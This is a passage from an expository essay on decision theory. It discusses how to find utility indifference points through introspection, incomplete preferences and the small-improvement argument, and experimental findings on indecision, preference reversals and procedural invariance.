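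You can't tell which rule you follow from one indifference point. A point of 0.82 fits a ratio of 2 if you square the chances, and a ratio of about 4.5 if you don't. You can learn more from several choices together. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, squaring is consistent with the preferences Allais described as long as the utility of $2,400 is between about 0.85 and 0.94 of the utility of $2,500. Expected utility is inconsistent with those preferences whatever the utilities are. So if your own choices follow Allais's pattern, you have some reason not to use r / (1 + r).

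Thinking harder may not get rid of the pattern. Moscati and Zappia's *Between Worlds* discusses the paradox Ellsberg published in 1961, which involves gambles with uncertain outcomes. Ellsberg observed that several reasonable people expressed deliberate preferences that violated Savage's version of expected utility theory. Even *Pinpointing Utility* treats the wish to follow the axioms as one more intuition to weigh against the rest. It leaves open whether removing an inconsistency corrects a mistake or loses something the person values.

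### Inferring what you want

The procedure also assumes you can find out how strongly you feel about each job. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes how people do this when the answer doesn't come at once. Her example is Katherine, who is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. Katherine doesn't know whether she wants another child, but feels there is an answer.

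Katherine starts to notice what she imagines and feels. She lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, and waits to see whether this seems right. It may not, and she may notice that she only ever imagines a child exactly like the one she has, and conclude that what she really wants is to have *him* again.

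Lawlor calls this inference from internal promptings. Katherine asks what is making her think these thoughts, and infers the desire that most likely caused them. She has probably found the right desire if it explains what she has been imagining and her imaginings then change, for instance from wondering whether she wants a child to planning for one. Lawlor says that no sign is certain, since some people are uncomfortable not knowing and accept the first answer they can live with.

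You could likewise imagine the better employer withdrawing its offer. If you feel relieved, that is some evidence that you want to stay, but it doesn't tell you whether r is 2 or 3. Lawlor speculates that desires produce images because images get attention, which helps people act on their desires. If so, an image may be vivid because it competes well for attention. A frightening picture of unemployment might come to mind ten times as often as a pleasant picture of the new office, and r could still be 2.

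Quassim Cassam defends a broader version of Lawlor's view in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). In the chapter *Self-Knowledge and Inference*, he argues that inference is a key source of our knowledge of our own beliefs and desires. The evidence may be your thoughts and feelings, or what you do. Someone who orders champagne may realise as they say the words that they want a vodka martini. They may have changed their mind, or their reaction may show them what they wanted all along. Similarly, you could tell a friend that you are taking the 0.68 gamble and see how it feels to have said so.

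Cassam also uses a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave 60 students long, repetitive tasks. They paid some students $1, and others $20, to tell a waiting student that the tasks were enjoyable. A third group only did the tasks. The students who got $1 rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than those who got $20, whose ratings were about the same as the third group's. The psychologist Daryl Bem explained that the students who got $1 inferred that they must have enjoyed the tasks, because a dollar was too little to account for their saying so.

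Cassam admits that Bem's theory is controversial. If it is right, the students inferred their attitudes from what they did, and the inference probably misled them. Someone who once turned down a good offer for no particular reason might likewise conclude that they must love their present job, and so set r too high.

The philosopher Richard Moran objects that if you know a desire only by inference, you are a stranger to it, as you might be if a therapist had told you about it. He thinks you ordinarily know what you want by considering the reasons for wanting something and making up your mind. Lawlor replies that what you want and what to want are different questions, since you can decide that something isn't worth having and still want it.

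Cassam adds that reasoning can also make a desire seem foreign. He imagines a different Katherine, who has no children and has never wanted any, but convinces herself that she ought to have a child because she might later regret not having one. Even if she comes to want a child, the desire may not feel like hers. Someone who calculates that they should give up their job for any chance above 0.67 could easily feel the same way about that preference.

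The philosopher John Broome has argued that you can have preferences between options that you could never be given a choice between. For example, you might compare keeping your job after turning down a better one with keeping it when no one had offered you anything else. You never face a choice between these two, so you can't learn which you prefer from what you do, and you may have no distinct feeling about it. To find out, it seems you have to ask which would be *better*.

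Broome uses such cases against a moderate follower of David Hume, who thinks that no single preference can be irrational, though a set of them can be inconsistent. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that Broome's argument in *Weighing Goods* (1991) has some force but doesn't undermine the moderate view. Even if the reply is right about rationality, Broome's cases leave open how you know such preferences.

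Daniel Hausman defended the view in 2012 that a preference is a judgement that compares options, taking everything into account. On this view, you know what you prefer by making the judgement, and if you have never considered a 0.68 gamble, you may not have a preference about it yet.

Thoma (2021) disagrees. She thinks your preferences depend on how desirable the options are in light of all your relevant attitudes, whether or not you have judged how desirable they are. You could reach the correct judgement by ideal deliberation, but you could also get it wrong. So on Hausman's view you create your preference about the 0.68 gamble by considering it carefully, while on Thoma's you discover a preference that your other attitudes already determine.

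The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff makes a related distinction between articulated values, which people already hold on the specific question, and basic values, from which they have to derive an answer. Most people have an articulated preference between tea and coffee, but probably not between a job and a 0.68 chance of another. To derive one, you might give points to what each step would bring. Keeping your job instead of losing it might be worth 50 points for the income, 20 for the company and 10 for the routine, 80 in all. Moving to the better job might add 30 for more interesting work and 20 for higher pay, but lose 10 for shorter evenings. That makes 40 in all, so the ratio is again 2.

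Adding points like this also assumes that the value of each part doesn't depend on the others. *Pinpointing Utility* warns that utilities belong to whole outcomes, and gives the example of someone who enjoys sandwiches and enjoys sunshine but hates having both at once. Interesting work may be worth much less than 30 points if you are too tired to enjoy it. You can often treat the parts as independent, but you have to check whether this is true of the jobs in question.

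Fischhoff and his colleagues also point out that people look for cues when they derive specific preferences, and that the world may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative" in supplying them. A recruiter who spends an hour on the new office and a minute on job security may change how many points you give each. Baron agrees that people often have to construct their answers because they lack information, such as how an oil spill affects sea otters, but he doesn't think this means they have no values to measure. For example, you may be quite sure how much security matters to you without knowing how secure either job is.

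### Where the reasoning stops

All this reasoning needs a starting point. You got 0.67 from a ratio of 2, which you got by judging that one step feels twice as large as the other. You could instead derive the ratio from points for income and evenings, but you would need a source for the points. Either the search for a source never ends or it ends in a comparison that you simply feel, in which case careful consideration depends on introspection. Webber (2016) makes a similar objection to Moran, arguing that deliberation can tell you your desires only if you already have some other way of knowing them.

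Cassam discusses a general form of the objection, on which inferring one belief about yourself always requires another belief that you already know you have. He replies that Katherine infers her desire from passing thoughts and imaginings, which are neither beliefs nor lasting desires. She might know about these without inferring them from anything, and the chain of inferences would stop there. Pedrini, in *The "crux" of internal promptings*, takes Cassam to promise in his book to explain even this knowledge by inference, and doubts that he can. Cassam's view of lasting desires doesn't require such an explanation, but without one he has to accept that some knowledge of our own minds is direct.

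He also thinks that "just knowing" what you want and having to work it out differ only in degree, because quick answers may come from inferences you hardly notice. If he is right, you may reason in much the same way when you accept a 0.95 chance at once as when you need an hour and a sheet of paper to decide on a 0.68 chance. The two accounts of how you find an indifference point would then differ mainly in how much reasoning comes between the feeling and the answer.

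Splitting a judgment into parts can still make it easier to check. You can guess the area of a room by looking at it, or you can guess its length and width and multiply. Both methods depend on your eyes, but with the second you can look at one wall again, and someone else can check the multiplication. In the same way, if you have written down that having no job is twice as far below your present job as the better job is above it, you can notice that you left out the mortgage. If you only feel that 0.67 is about right, it is harder to know what to reconsider.

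The calculation also adds a source of error that introspection doesn't have. If you square chances without realising it, the formula r / (1 + r) puts your indifference point 0.15 too low when r is 2. Comparing the result with your reactions to actual gambles may reveal the error, but only if you can trust those reactions, and you did the calculation because you weren't sure you could.

The reasoning might instead end in a decision. Derek Baker argues that your judgement about what you want most sometimes helps to make itself true. If your feelings allow any ratio between 1.5 and 3, settling on 2 might be part of what makes 0.67 your indifference point. You probably couldn't make it 0.9 this way, because that would need a ratio of 9.

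## Telling indifference from indecision and from ignorance of one's own preference

Suppose that after introspection and arithmetic you still can't say whether you would give up your present job for a 0.68 chance of the job you most want. You may be indifferent, in which case 0.68 is your indifference point. You may prefer one option without being able to tell which, in which case your indifference point is some other probability. Or your preference may be incomplete, meaning that you neither prefer one option nor regard them as equally good, and you may have no indifference point. People can say "I can't choose" in any of these cases, so measuring their preferences requires some other way to tell the cases apart.

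### Adding a little to one option

Savage's test for indifference is to add a small bonus to one option. Philosophers later turned this test into an argument that some preferences are incomplete. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa in 1974 and takes his main example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In the example, you are choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and neither seems better. Chang thinks that adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary needn't make you prefer law.

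1. You prefer neither law nor philosophy.
2. You prefer law with the extra $1,000 to law without it.
3. You don't prefer law with the extra $1,000 to philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good for you, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy, so the extra $1,000 would settle the choice.
5. It doesn't settle the choice, so they aren't equally good for you. Since you prefer neither, your preference is incomplete.

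You can run the same test on the standard gamble. If you are indifferent between your present job and a 0.68 chance of the better one, raising the chance to 0.69 should make you prefer the gamble. If it doesn't, you can keep raising the chance until you do. Someone who has no preference between the job and the gamble when the chance is anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 will still be undecided at 0.75 but will take the gamble at 0.81. You can find the bottom of that range by lowering the chance in the same way. The improvement therefore has to be small compared with the range, or it will settle the choice even for someone whose preference is incomplete.

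Step 4 relies on transitivity. Raleigh points out that you could just as well assume completeness and reject transitivity instead. If you prefer neither career, you must then be indifferent between them, and since the extra $1,000 doesn't settle the choice, your preferences aren't transitive. He mentions experiments by Messerli and Reuter (2016), which suggest that most people would violate transitivity in cases like this. For someone who only wants to measure utility, it makes little difference which axiom fails, because having two utilities for the same job is hardly better than having none. The standard gamble gives your present job two utilities if you are indifferent between the job and the gamble at both 0.68 and 0.69.

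Chang thinks that law and philosophy may be *on a par*, which she considers a fourth way for options to compare, besides one being better, worse or equally good. Parity therefore differs from incomparability, but the test doesn't distinguish them, because a small improvement to one option may leave the choice open in either case.

### Preferences you can't detect

Step 1 of the argument also assumes that you prefer neither career, but you can observe only that you don't notice a preference. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a rational person in this position should conclude only that they are uncertain how the options compare. Suppose your true indifference point is 0.70 and, as in Williamson's argument about margins for error, you can't tell what you prefer within 0.05 of it. At 0.68 you prefer your present job, and at 0.71 you prefer the gamble, but you say "I can't choose" both times. You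 would give the same answers if you had no preference anywhere between 0.65 and 0.75.

Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, use ignorance to defend the view that options in small-improvement cases are comparable and that no two options can be on a par. Their defence depends on epistemicism, the theory that vague words have exact boundaries which no one can know, so that removing one particular grain stops a heap from being a heap. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, had argued more cautiously that the small-improvement argument fails to distinguish incomparability from vagueness. He and Johan Gustafsson later claimed that its two main premises conflict, so no one should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict.

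Ignorance is a natural explanation for having no clear preference between two careers, since you know little about how either would turn out, but it is a less natural one for two songs you have just heard. You may prefer neither song, and still prefer neither after hearing a slightly cleaner recording of one, though there seems to be nothing left to learn about the songs. A defender of comparability has to say that you still have something to learn about yourself. This is easier to accept if your other attitudes determine what you prefer before you have worked it out, as Thoma argued in 2021. If a preference is a judgement, as Hausman holds, you may not have made one yet, so there may be no preference to discover.

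Ignorance and incompleteness can also call for different decisions. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* includes a puzzle from Caspar Hare about two closed boxes. One contains a voucher for a ski holiday and the other a voucher for a beach holiday, and a coin toss determined which voucher went in which box. Someone then adds $20 to the larger box. If you prefer one of the holidays but don't know which, you should take the larger box, since each box gives you an even chance of the holiday you prefer and only the larger one has the $20.

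But suppose you have no preference between the holidays, and $20 wouldn't give you one. The larger box still offers better prospects, an even chance of either holiday plus $20. Yet however the coin landed, you don't prefer the larger box's contents to the other's. Doody reports that some philosophers think you must take the larger box, while others think you may take either. The second view makes sense only if you really lack a preference.

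### Noise or a gap

If you have a preference that you can't reliably detect, your choices should be inconsistent in a particular way. Suppose your indifference point is exactly 0.70, but each time you consider a gamble you misjudge its value a little, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A common model gives the chance that you choose the gamble as

1 / (1 + exp(−(p − p*) / s)),

where p* is your indifference point and s is the amount of noise. With s = 0.05, you choose the gamble half the time at 0.70, 73 per cent of the time at 0.75, 88 per cent at 0.80 and 95 per cent at 0.85. As s approaches zero, the curve turns into a sudden switch at p*. Your preferences are complete throughout, and only your perception of them is unreliable.

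The small-improvement test works badly on someone like this. Raising the chance from 0.70 to 0.71 makes them choose the gamble 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. An experimenter would need roughly 800 choices to have a good chance of detecting this difference, and the person would start remembering their answers long before that.

Choices are easier to compare over a wider range. If you have no preference anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 and pick arbitrarily in that range when forced to choose, the two explanations predict different frequencies.

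| Chance of the better job | Choices of the gamble with noise around 0.70 | Choices of the gamble with a gap from 0.60 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.65 | 27% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 95% | 100% |

Even twenty choices at 0.65 and twenty at 0.75 would help distinguish noise from a gap. With noise, you would take the gamble about 5 times at 0.65 and 15 times at 0.75, while with a gap you would take it about 10 times at each.

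Forced choices can still mislead, because people with no preference may choose systematically. If you keep your present job whenever you are undecided, you will seem to have a precise indifference point at 0.80. If you lean towards the gamble as its odds improve, your choices may follow the noise curve.

It would therefore help to let people decline to choose, and to repeat those questions too. Someone with a fixed gap should decline to choose on the same gambles each time, while someone with noisy perception should decline erratically. More time or practice should reduce noise but leave a gap unchanged. Even this isn't conclusive, since someone who thinks longer may form a preference they didn't have before.

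### Choosing between lines

In *The random thickness of indifference*, Duffy and Smith (2024) showed 113 people pairs of lines and paid them up to $10 according to the length of the line they chose. The longer line was always 240 pixels, and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Everyone knew that one line was longer, so they knew the two were never worth the same. Each person judged each of 12 pairs ten times. For each pair, they had to choose a line in five trials, and in the other five they could also let the computer flip a coin.

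When people had to choose, they picked the longer line 49.7 per cent of the time if the lines differed by 1 pixel. The figure rose to 69 per cent at 5 pixels, 80 at 9, 91 at 15 and 96 at 20. The noise formula fits this well if p* is a difference of zero and s is about 6.4 pixels. It gives 54 per cent at 1 pixel and matches the other four figures to the nearest per cent. These figures combine everyone's choices, so they don't show that each person's choices followed the same curve.

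When the coin was available, people used it in 19 per cent of trials at 1 pixel and in 2 per cent at 30 pixels. Only 21 of the 113 never used it. So people will decline to choose even when they know that one option is better, as Regan's objection suggests. They lost little by doing so at 1 pixel, where their own choices did no better than a coin.

They were also inconsistent about when they declined. Duffy and Smith counted 518 sets of five identical trials in which someone used the coin at least once, and the person used it all five times in only 3 of those sets. If people are equally inconsistent about jobs, a single "I can't choose" is very weak evidence of a lasting gap in their preferences.

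### Choosing between gambles

Experiments on gambles are harder to interpret because no one can check a preference between gambles against an outside measurement. David Butler and Graham Loomes (2007) asked people for ranges instead of points. You might be sure, for example, that a ticket is worth more than $8 to you and less than $12, but unsure about the sums in between. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports that people gave ranges of certainty equivalents and probability equivalents for two lotteries, and also chose between them repeatedly. Butler and Loomes didn't pay people according to the ranges they gave, so people had little reason to think hard about where a range should end.

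Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva gave people lists in which each row offered a choice, for real money, between a lottery and a sure payment. People could also randomise between the two instead of choosing. Someone who maximises expected utility should be willing to randomise in at most one row, where the two options are equally good. Duffy and Smith report that more than 70 per cent of people randomised in two or more rows. In an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva, people answered the same question several times, and about 70 per cent changed their answer at least once.

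In *Indecisiveness* (Qiu, 2019), people used a slider to set the odds of receiving €20 in a month rather than an immediate payment, which ranged from €11 to €20. A large majority gave both options some chance for at least two of the immediate payments, and gave the delayed €20 a smaller chance as the immediate payment rose. They evidently leaned one way or the other even when they declined to choose outright.

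People may also randomise because they enjoy gambling or want to hedge, so Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let participants say that they didn't know their preference. In their main experiment, 501 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 or $2. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they didn't know. In a separate part, they had to pick one.

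Paying people for these answers was difficult, because someone with no preference can't be given the gamble they prefer. Nielsen and Rigotti used an algorithm that learned from the answers and picked a gamble for each person from a pair that person had never compared. The algorithm did not use any comparison where the person had said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti admit that people could in principle manipulate the algorithm, though few seem to have understood it well enough to try.

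Of the 501 people, 39 per cent said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles, but they said so in only 2 to 3 per cent of comparisons. They didn't seem to be confusing this with indifference. When they compared a gamble with itself, more than 90 per cent ranked the two the same. They mostly said they didn't know when the gambles had very different payoffs, and mostly reported indifference when the gambles were similar. This is some evidence against a model with a single amount of noise, because it suggests that very different options are harder to compare than similar ones, even when neither is clearly better.

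Uncertainty about the word of the day explained little of why people said they didn't know. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new groups the exact probabilities, 37 per cent still gave that answer at least once. But in another version, which hid some of the payoffs, 36 per cent said they didn't know how they ranked two gambles that differed only in an unknown amount. These people may well have preferred more money to less and not known which gamble paid more. So people can say they don't know because they lack information as well as because they lack a preference.

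Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Their choices violated transitivity 4.1 per cent of the time when they had to pick, against 1.9 per cent for the strict preferences they gave when they could decline. Forced choices also contradicted 15 per cent of the strict preferences the same people gave before or after. These reversals were most common in the comparisons where other people most often said they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the reversals come from gaps that people haven't noticed in their own preferences. Noise would produce the same pattern, since people near their indifference point should both reverse their choices and doubt them.

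The share of people who decline to choose depends heavily on how the experiment lets them do so. Nielsen and Rigotti compare their 39 per cent with about 10 per cent in experiments from the 1980s, where the experimenter chose for anyone who said "I do not know". In a study by Cubitt and colleagues (2015), 87 per cent said they were unsure about some row of a list, but they still had to give a switching point. In another study, 35 per cent paid a small cost to put off choosing between headsets. None of these figures can be read as the proportion of people with incomplete preferences.

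### Ranges that hedging can't explain

Halevy and colleagues designed an experiment to separate incomplete preferences from hedging. They offered people bets on which of two shapes was larger, and both bets paid the same prize. People gave a probability equivalent for each bet, either as a single number or as a range. The computer then drew a chance of winning at random. If that chance was above the person's range, they received a lottery with that chance of the prize. If it was below, they kept the bet, and if it was inside, they received the lottery or the bet with equal probability. People could also choose between the two bets or mix them.

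Someone with definite beliefs should give a single number for each bet, and the two numbers should add up to 1. Suppose you instead give a range of 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets. The following calculation shows that this can't be hedging, at least if your preferences are complete.

1. A chance of 0.54 lies inside both ranges. For the left bet, you have therefore accepted an even mix of the bet and a 0.54 lottery when you could have had the lottery alone.
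2. If the left shape is larger, this mix wins with probability (1 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.77. If the right shape is larger, it wins with probability 0.54 / 2 = 0.27.
3. For the right bet, the two probabilities are the other way round.
4. If you like to hedge and find each mix at least as good as the 0.54 lottery, you should find an even combination of the two mixes at least as good too.
5. That combination wins with probability 0.52 whichever shape is larger, which is clearly worse than 0.54.

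Halevy and colleagues found that many people's choices fitted definite beliefs. When they didn't, even very general models of complete preferences often couldn't account for them. This is stronger evidence of a gap in people's preferences than someone saying they don't know. But everyone presumably wanted the prize, so the gap comes from uncertainty about the shapes. It doesn't show that people lack preferences between outcomes they understand, such as two jobs.

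A single number can also hide uncertainty. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked people how confident they were in their own estimates, to see whether uncertainty was related to how they treated probabilities. They didn't tie payment to the answers about confidence. As Halevy and colleagues describe the model, an unsure person reports a weighted average of two numbers rather than a range. For example, your best guess at your indifference point might be 0.9, and you might fall back on 0.5 when you have no idea. If you give your guess three-quarters of the weight, you will report 0.8. You might repeat 0.8 every time, so your answers would look precise unless someone asked how sure you were.

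### When people flip a coin

Someone who flips a coin to make a choice may not be indifferent. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this with 15 hypothetical choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the study, 62 people could choose a patient or flip a coin, while another 60 had to choose a patient.

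The group that had to choose cast 751 votes for the more popular patient in each pair and 149 for the other, so the popular patients got 83 per cent of the votes. The group that could flip a coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patients and 74 for the others, and flipped the coin 275 times. If you discard the coin flips, the popular patients get 89 per cent. If you count each flip as half a vote for each patient, they get 77 per cent. The researchers found that both figures differ from 83 per cent at the 1 per cent significance level. Each person's 15 votes probably weren't independent, so the evidence may be weaker than this suggests.

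Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose. If everyone who flipped a coin had been indifferent, you would expect an even split. The people who flipped may have had weak preferences that they didn't trust, or they may have preferred one patient quite clearly but not wanted to be responsible for the decision, which McElfresh and colleagues say is common in moral choices.

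They describe other reasons for indecision. People may find both options too poor to accept, or so attractive that giving up either is painful. Each option may be better in one respect and worse in another. Someone with a complete ranking of the patients could still decline to choose for any of these reasons, so how often people flip coins doesn't show how often their preferences are incomplete.

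### A point, an interval or nothing

If your choices shift steadily from your present job to the gamble as the odds improve, a measurer can record an indifference point and the noise around it, such as 0.70 with s = 0.05. If you choose the gamble about half the time over a wide range of odds, or consistently say you have no preference there, it is better to record both ends of the range.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, argues that it is a mistake for a measurer to settle on one number on the grounds that expected utility theory requires you to have precise preferences. Even if you ought to make your preferences precise, there may be nothing in the theory or your present attitudes that determines how. She imagines someone choosing between a small, tasteful flat near work and a large, tacky one near the countryside. They may have no settled way of weighing a short commute against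 being close to nature. If so, a measurer who chooses the weights for them is no longer reporting what they want.

Whether it is reasonable to use the midpoint of an interval depends on what the interval means. Suppose a measurer records your interval as 0.60 to 0.80, and you are deciding whether to leave the troubled employer. If you have a true indifference point and every value in the interval is equally likely, you can average them to get 0.70, which makes the rival's offer slightly better. If you have no preference within the interval, nothing makes 0.70 more accurate than 0.75, which would make staying better. The measurer should therefore record how they obtained the interval, including whether you could decline to choose and whether you gave the same answers twice.

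Sometimes it is best not to record a number. If you decline every gamble between 0.05 and 0.95, the interval is too wide to help much with any decision. If you refuse to choose between two patients because you don't think the decision should be yours, the measurer should record that reason instead, because even a narrow interval would misrepresent it as a fact about how much you value each patient's life.

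## When two ways of asking give two indifference points

A researcher can look for your indifference point by asking for a probability equivalent or a certainty equivalent. If you already have a definite preference and each question only gets you to report it, the two answers should agree. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) call this requirement procedural invariance, which means that your options should come out in the same order whichever method the researcher uses.

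### The round trip

Suppose a sure $40 is exactly as good to you as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. If someone then asks what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $40, you should say 50 per cent, because you have already compared these two options.

This is true even if you don't follow expected utility. Give nothing a utility of 0 and $100 a utility of 1, and let w(p) be the weight you put on a chance p. Your first answer means that

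u($40) = w(0.5).

If your second answer is q, then

u($40) = w(q).

So w(q) = w(0.5), and as long as you put more weight on better chances, q has to be 0.5. For example, if someone squares chances, $40 must have a utility of 0.25 for them. The chance they find as good as $40 must then have a square of 0.25, so it is also 0.5. Squaring changes the utility their answers imply, but it can't make those answers inconsistent.

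Hershey and Schoemaker ran this test in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* (1985). They asked each person for either a certainty equivalent or a probability equivalent, and later for the matching equivalent of the other kind. The answers were seriously inconsistent in all four experiments, which covered gains and losses and both orders of asking. The size of the gap depended strongly on how the person felt about risk to begin with and on whether the money was a gain or a loss.

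Careless answers would not produce this pattern. Random errors can create a bias, because an error in the first answer carries over into the second question and utility is usually curved, but the bias is often small. Suppose your utility for a sum rises with its 0.756th power, which makes $40 worth half as much to you as $100, but you carelessly answer $20 half the time and $60 the other half. The chances of winning $100 that you then judge equal to those sums will average about 49 per cent instead of 50. Hershey and Schoemaker found that random error could bias the results, but not in a way that explained what they saw.

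### Treating the sure thing as already yours

Their preferred explanation is that the second question changes what people count as a loss. When someone asks you what chance of $100 is as good as $40, you may start to think of the $40 as yours. The gamble then offers a gain of $60 or a loss of $40, instead of $100 or nothing. Most people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so they ask for better odds.

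The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin have a model that makes this precise. You compare what you get with what you expected, and losses count for more than gains. If $40 has a utility of 0.5, the gamble can take you up by 0.5 or down by 0.5. Suppose losses count 2.2 times as much as gains. You are indifferent when

q × 0.5 = (1 − q) × 0.5 × 2.2,

which gives q = 2.2 / 3.2, or about 0.69. You started with a 50 per cent chance, turned it into $40, and came back with 69 per cent.

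In this model, loss aversion has no such effect on the first question. There you expect the gamble, so you compare whatever you get with $100 half the time and with nothing half the time. If you swap the gamble for $40, you face a loss of 0.5 half the time. If you keep it, you face a loss of 1 a quarter of the time, when you get nothing and compare it with $100. The average loss is 0.25 either way. The gains balance in the same way, so $40 is still the right price however much you hate losing.

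In *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, Sprenger (2010) tested this prediction on 136 students. One group saw lists with a fixed sum, such as $10, next to a chance of $30 that rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five. The other group saw lists with a fixed gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of $30, next to a rising sum. Everyone chose one option in each row, and Sprenger paid them according to their choice in one row picked at random. People with a fixed gamble valued it at close to its average payoff. Those with a fixed sum mostly required a gamble with a higher average payoff before they would give up the sum, and their odds of giving a risk-averse answer were three to four times as high.

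The figure of 2.2 comes from Sprenger's estimates for the group with fixed sums. The two groups contained different students, but he also reports a similar gap in data from 76 people who answered both kinds of question. He never told anyone that they owned anything or were trading, so the students apparently took whichever option stayed the same down the page as their starting point. For about half of them, he stapled miniature banknotes to the sheet to represent that option, which made almost no difference.

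The model's predictions didn't all hold. Sprenger also fixed a gamble between $30 and nothing and varied a gamble between $30 and $10. Under the model, people should again be neutral about risk, but for middling chances they weren't. The model's account of the gap also depends on the assumption that people take the fixed option as their starting point. In the version where people expect whatever they are going to choose, the gap should disappear.

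If the explanation is right, it matters a good deal for the job example, because the fixed option in the standard gamble is the job you actually have. If losses count 2.2 times as much as gains, the formula r / (1 + r) becomes 2.2r / (1 + 2.2r). Here r is the size of the drop to no job relative to the rise to the best job. An indifference point of 0.70 then means r is about 1.1 instead of 2.3. Your present job would be roughly halfway up the scale, and a 0.65 chance of the better one would look like a good offer.

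It isn't obvious that you should correct for this. If you would feel the loss of your job for years, that feeling is part of how bad it would be to have no job, and it should count. But if you would accept the 0.65 chance when you thought of yourself as having already resigned, and refuse it when you thought of yourself as employed, your answer depends on something that won't affect your life after you choose. To check, you could imagine that you had already swapped your job for a 0.65 chance of the better one, and ask how good a sure job would have to be before you swapped back.

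### Starting from a number

Other explanations concern how people arrive at an answer. People may start from a number in the question and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Or they may focus most on the quantity they are asked to state. Hershey and Schoemaker simulated anchoring, regret, deliberate misreporting and other possibilities, and found that each predicted some bias but none could explain their results alone.

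Anchoring does better with a different inconsistency, the preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The two bets have almost the same average payoff, $3.95 and $3.94. People first chose the bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it, which is its certainty equivalent. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it. In the first experiment, 173 students made hypothetical choices, and 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

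In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, 66 students named the most they would pay for a bet, rather than the least they would sell it for. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money, after long instructions and two chances to reconsider each answer.

| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
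| Selling prices, imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Selling prices, real money | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether unreliability alone could produce these figures. Suppose each person has one true ranking of the two bets but sometimes gets it wrong when choosing or pricing. You can then use the answers to calculate the share who truly prefer the safe bet multiplied by the share who truly prefer the long shot. This product can't be more than 0.25, its value when people divide equally, but the first experiment would need it to be 0.295. If people did divide equally, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, however unreliable everyone was.

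Their explanation is that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down. For the safe bet they start at $4 and hardly need to adjust. For the long shot they start at $16 and adjust too little. Some students multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it and forgot about the losses. That gives $3.96 for the safe bet and $5.28 for the long shot, which is enough for a reversal. When people choose between two bets, they have no obvious number to start from and can compare chances with chances and losses with losses.

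The second experiment supports this. Its 49 pairs of bets varied in how much larger the long shot's prize was and in how much people could lose on each bet. The relative size of the prizes correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). The difference in possible losses correlated strongly with which bet they chose (0.82) but not with which they priced higher.

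The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment in 1979 and still saw the reversals after controlling for the explanations that economists found most natural, such as people having no reason to take the task seriously.

### Finding the price through choices

If the trouble comes from having to name a number, it might help to offer choices instead. A measurer can offer you a bet or $5, then the bet or $6 if you choose the bet, and keep raising the amount until you switch. In 1990, Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce found fewer reversals when they located certainty equivalents through repeated choices than when they asked people to state them.

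In the same year, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman looked for the cause by adding a sure sum to the comparison. Say you choose the safe bet over the long shot, but price the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. They would also let you choose between each bet and $5. If you take the $5 over the long shot, you have overpriced the long shot, since you said it was worth $6. If you prefer the long shot to $5, but $5 to the safe bet, your choices are circular and the problem isn't only in the pricing. They concluded that overpricing the long shot was the main cause, and that circular choices accounted for a small part.

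This suggests that people's choices are fairly consistent with each other and that stated prices are the exception. But when Sprenger located both kinds of equivalent through choices, they still disagreed, because people started from a different option in each case. Choosing removes the need to translate a gamble into dollars, but not the effect of treating one option as already yours.

### The trade-off method

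Another approach is to ask questions whose distortions cancel out. The note *Lottery Equivalents* (1986) proposed comparing gambles with other gambles instead of sure amounts, because people seem to give certainty special weight. A decade later, Wakker and Deneffe's *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* extended this approach with the trade-off method, which doesn't require knowing the probabilities.

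In the main example, you have one of two diseases, doctors can't tell which, and you must choose an operation now. The usual operation gives you 5 years of life if you have the first disease and 6 years if you have the second. The new one gives you 2 years if you have the first disease and Y years if you have the second.

1. You say what Y would make the two operations equally good. Suppose you say 11.
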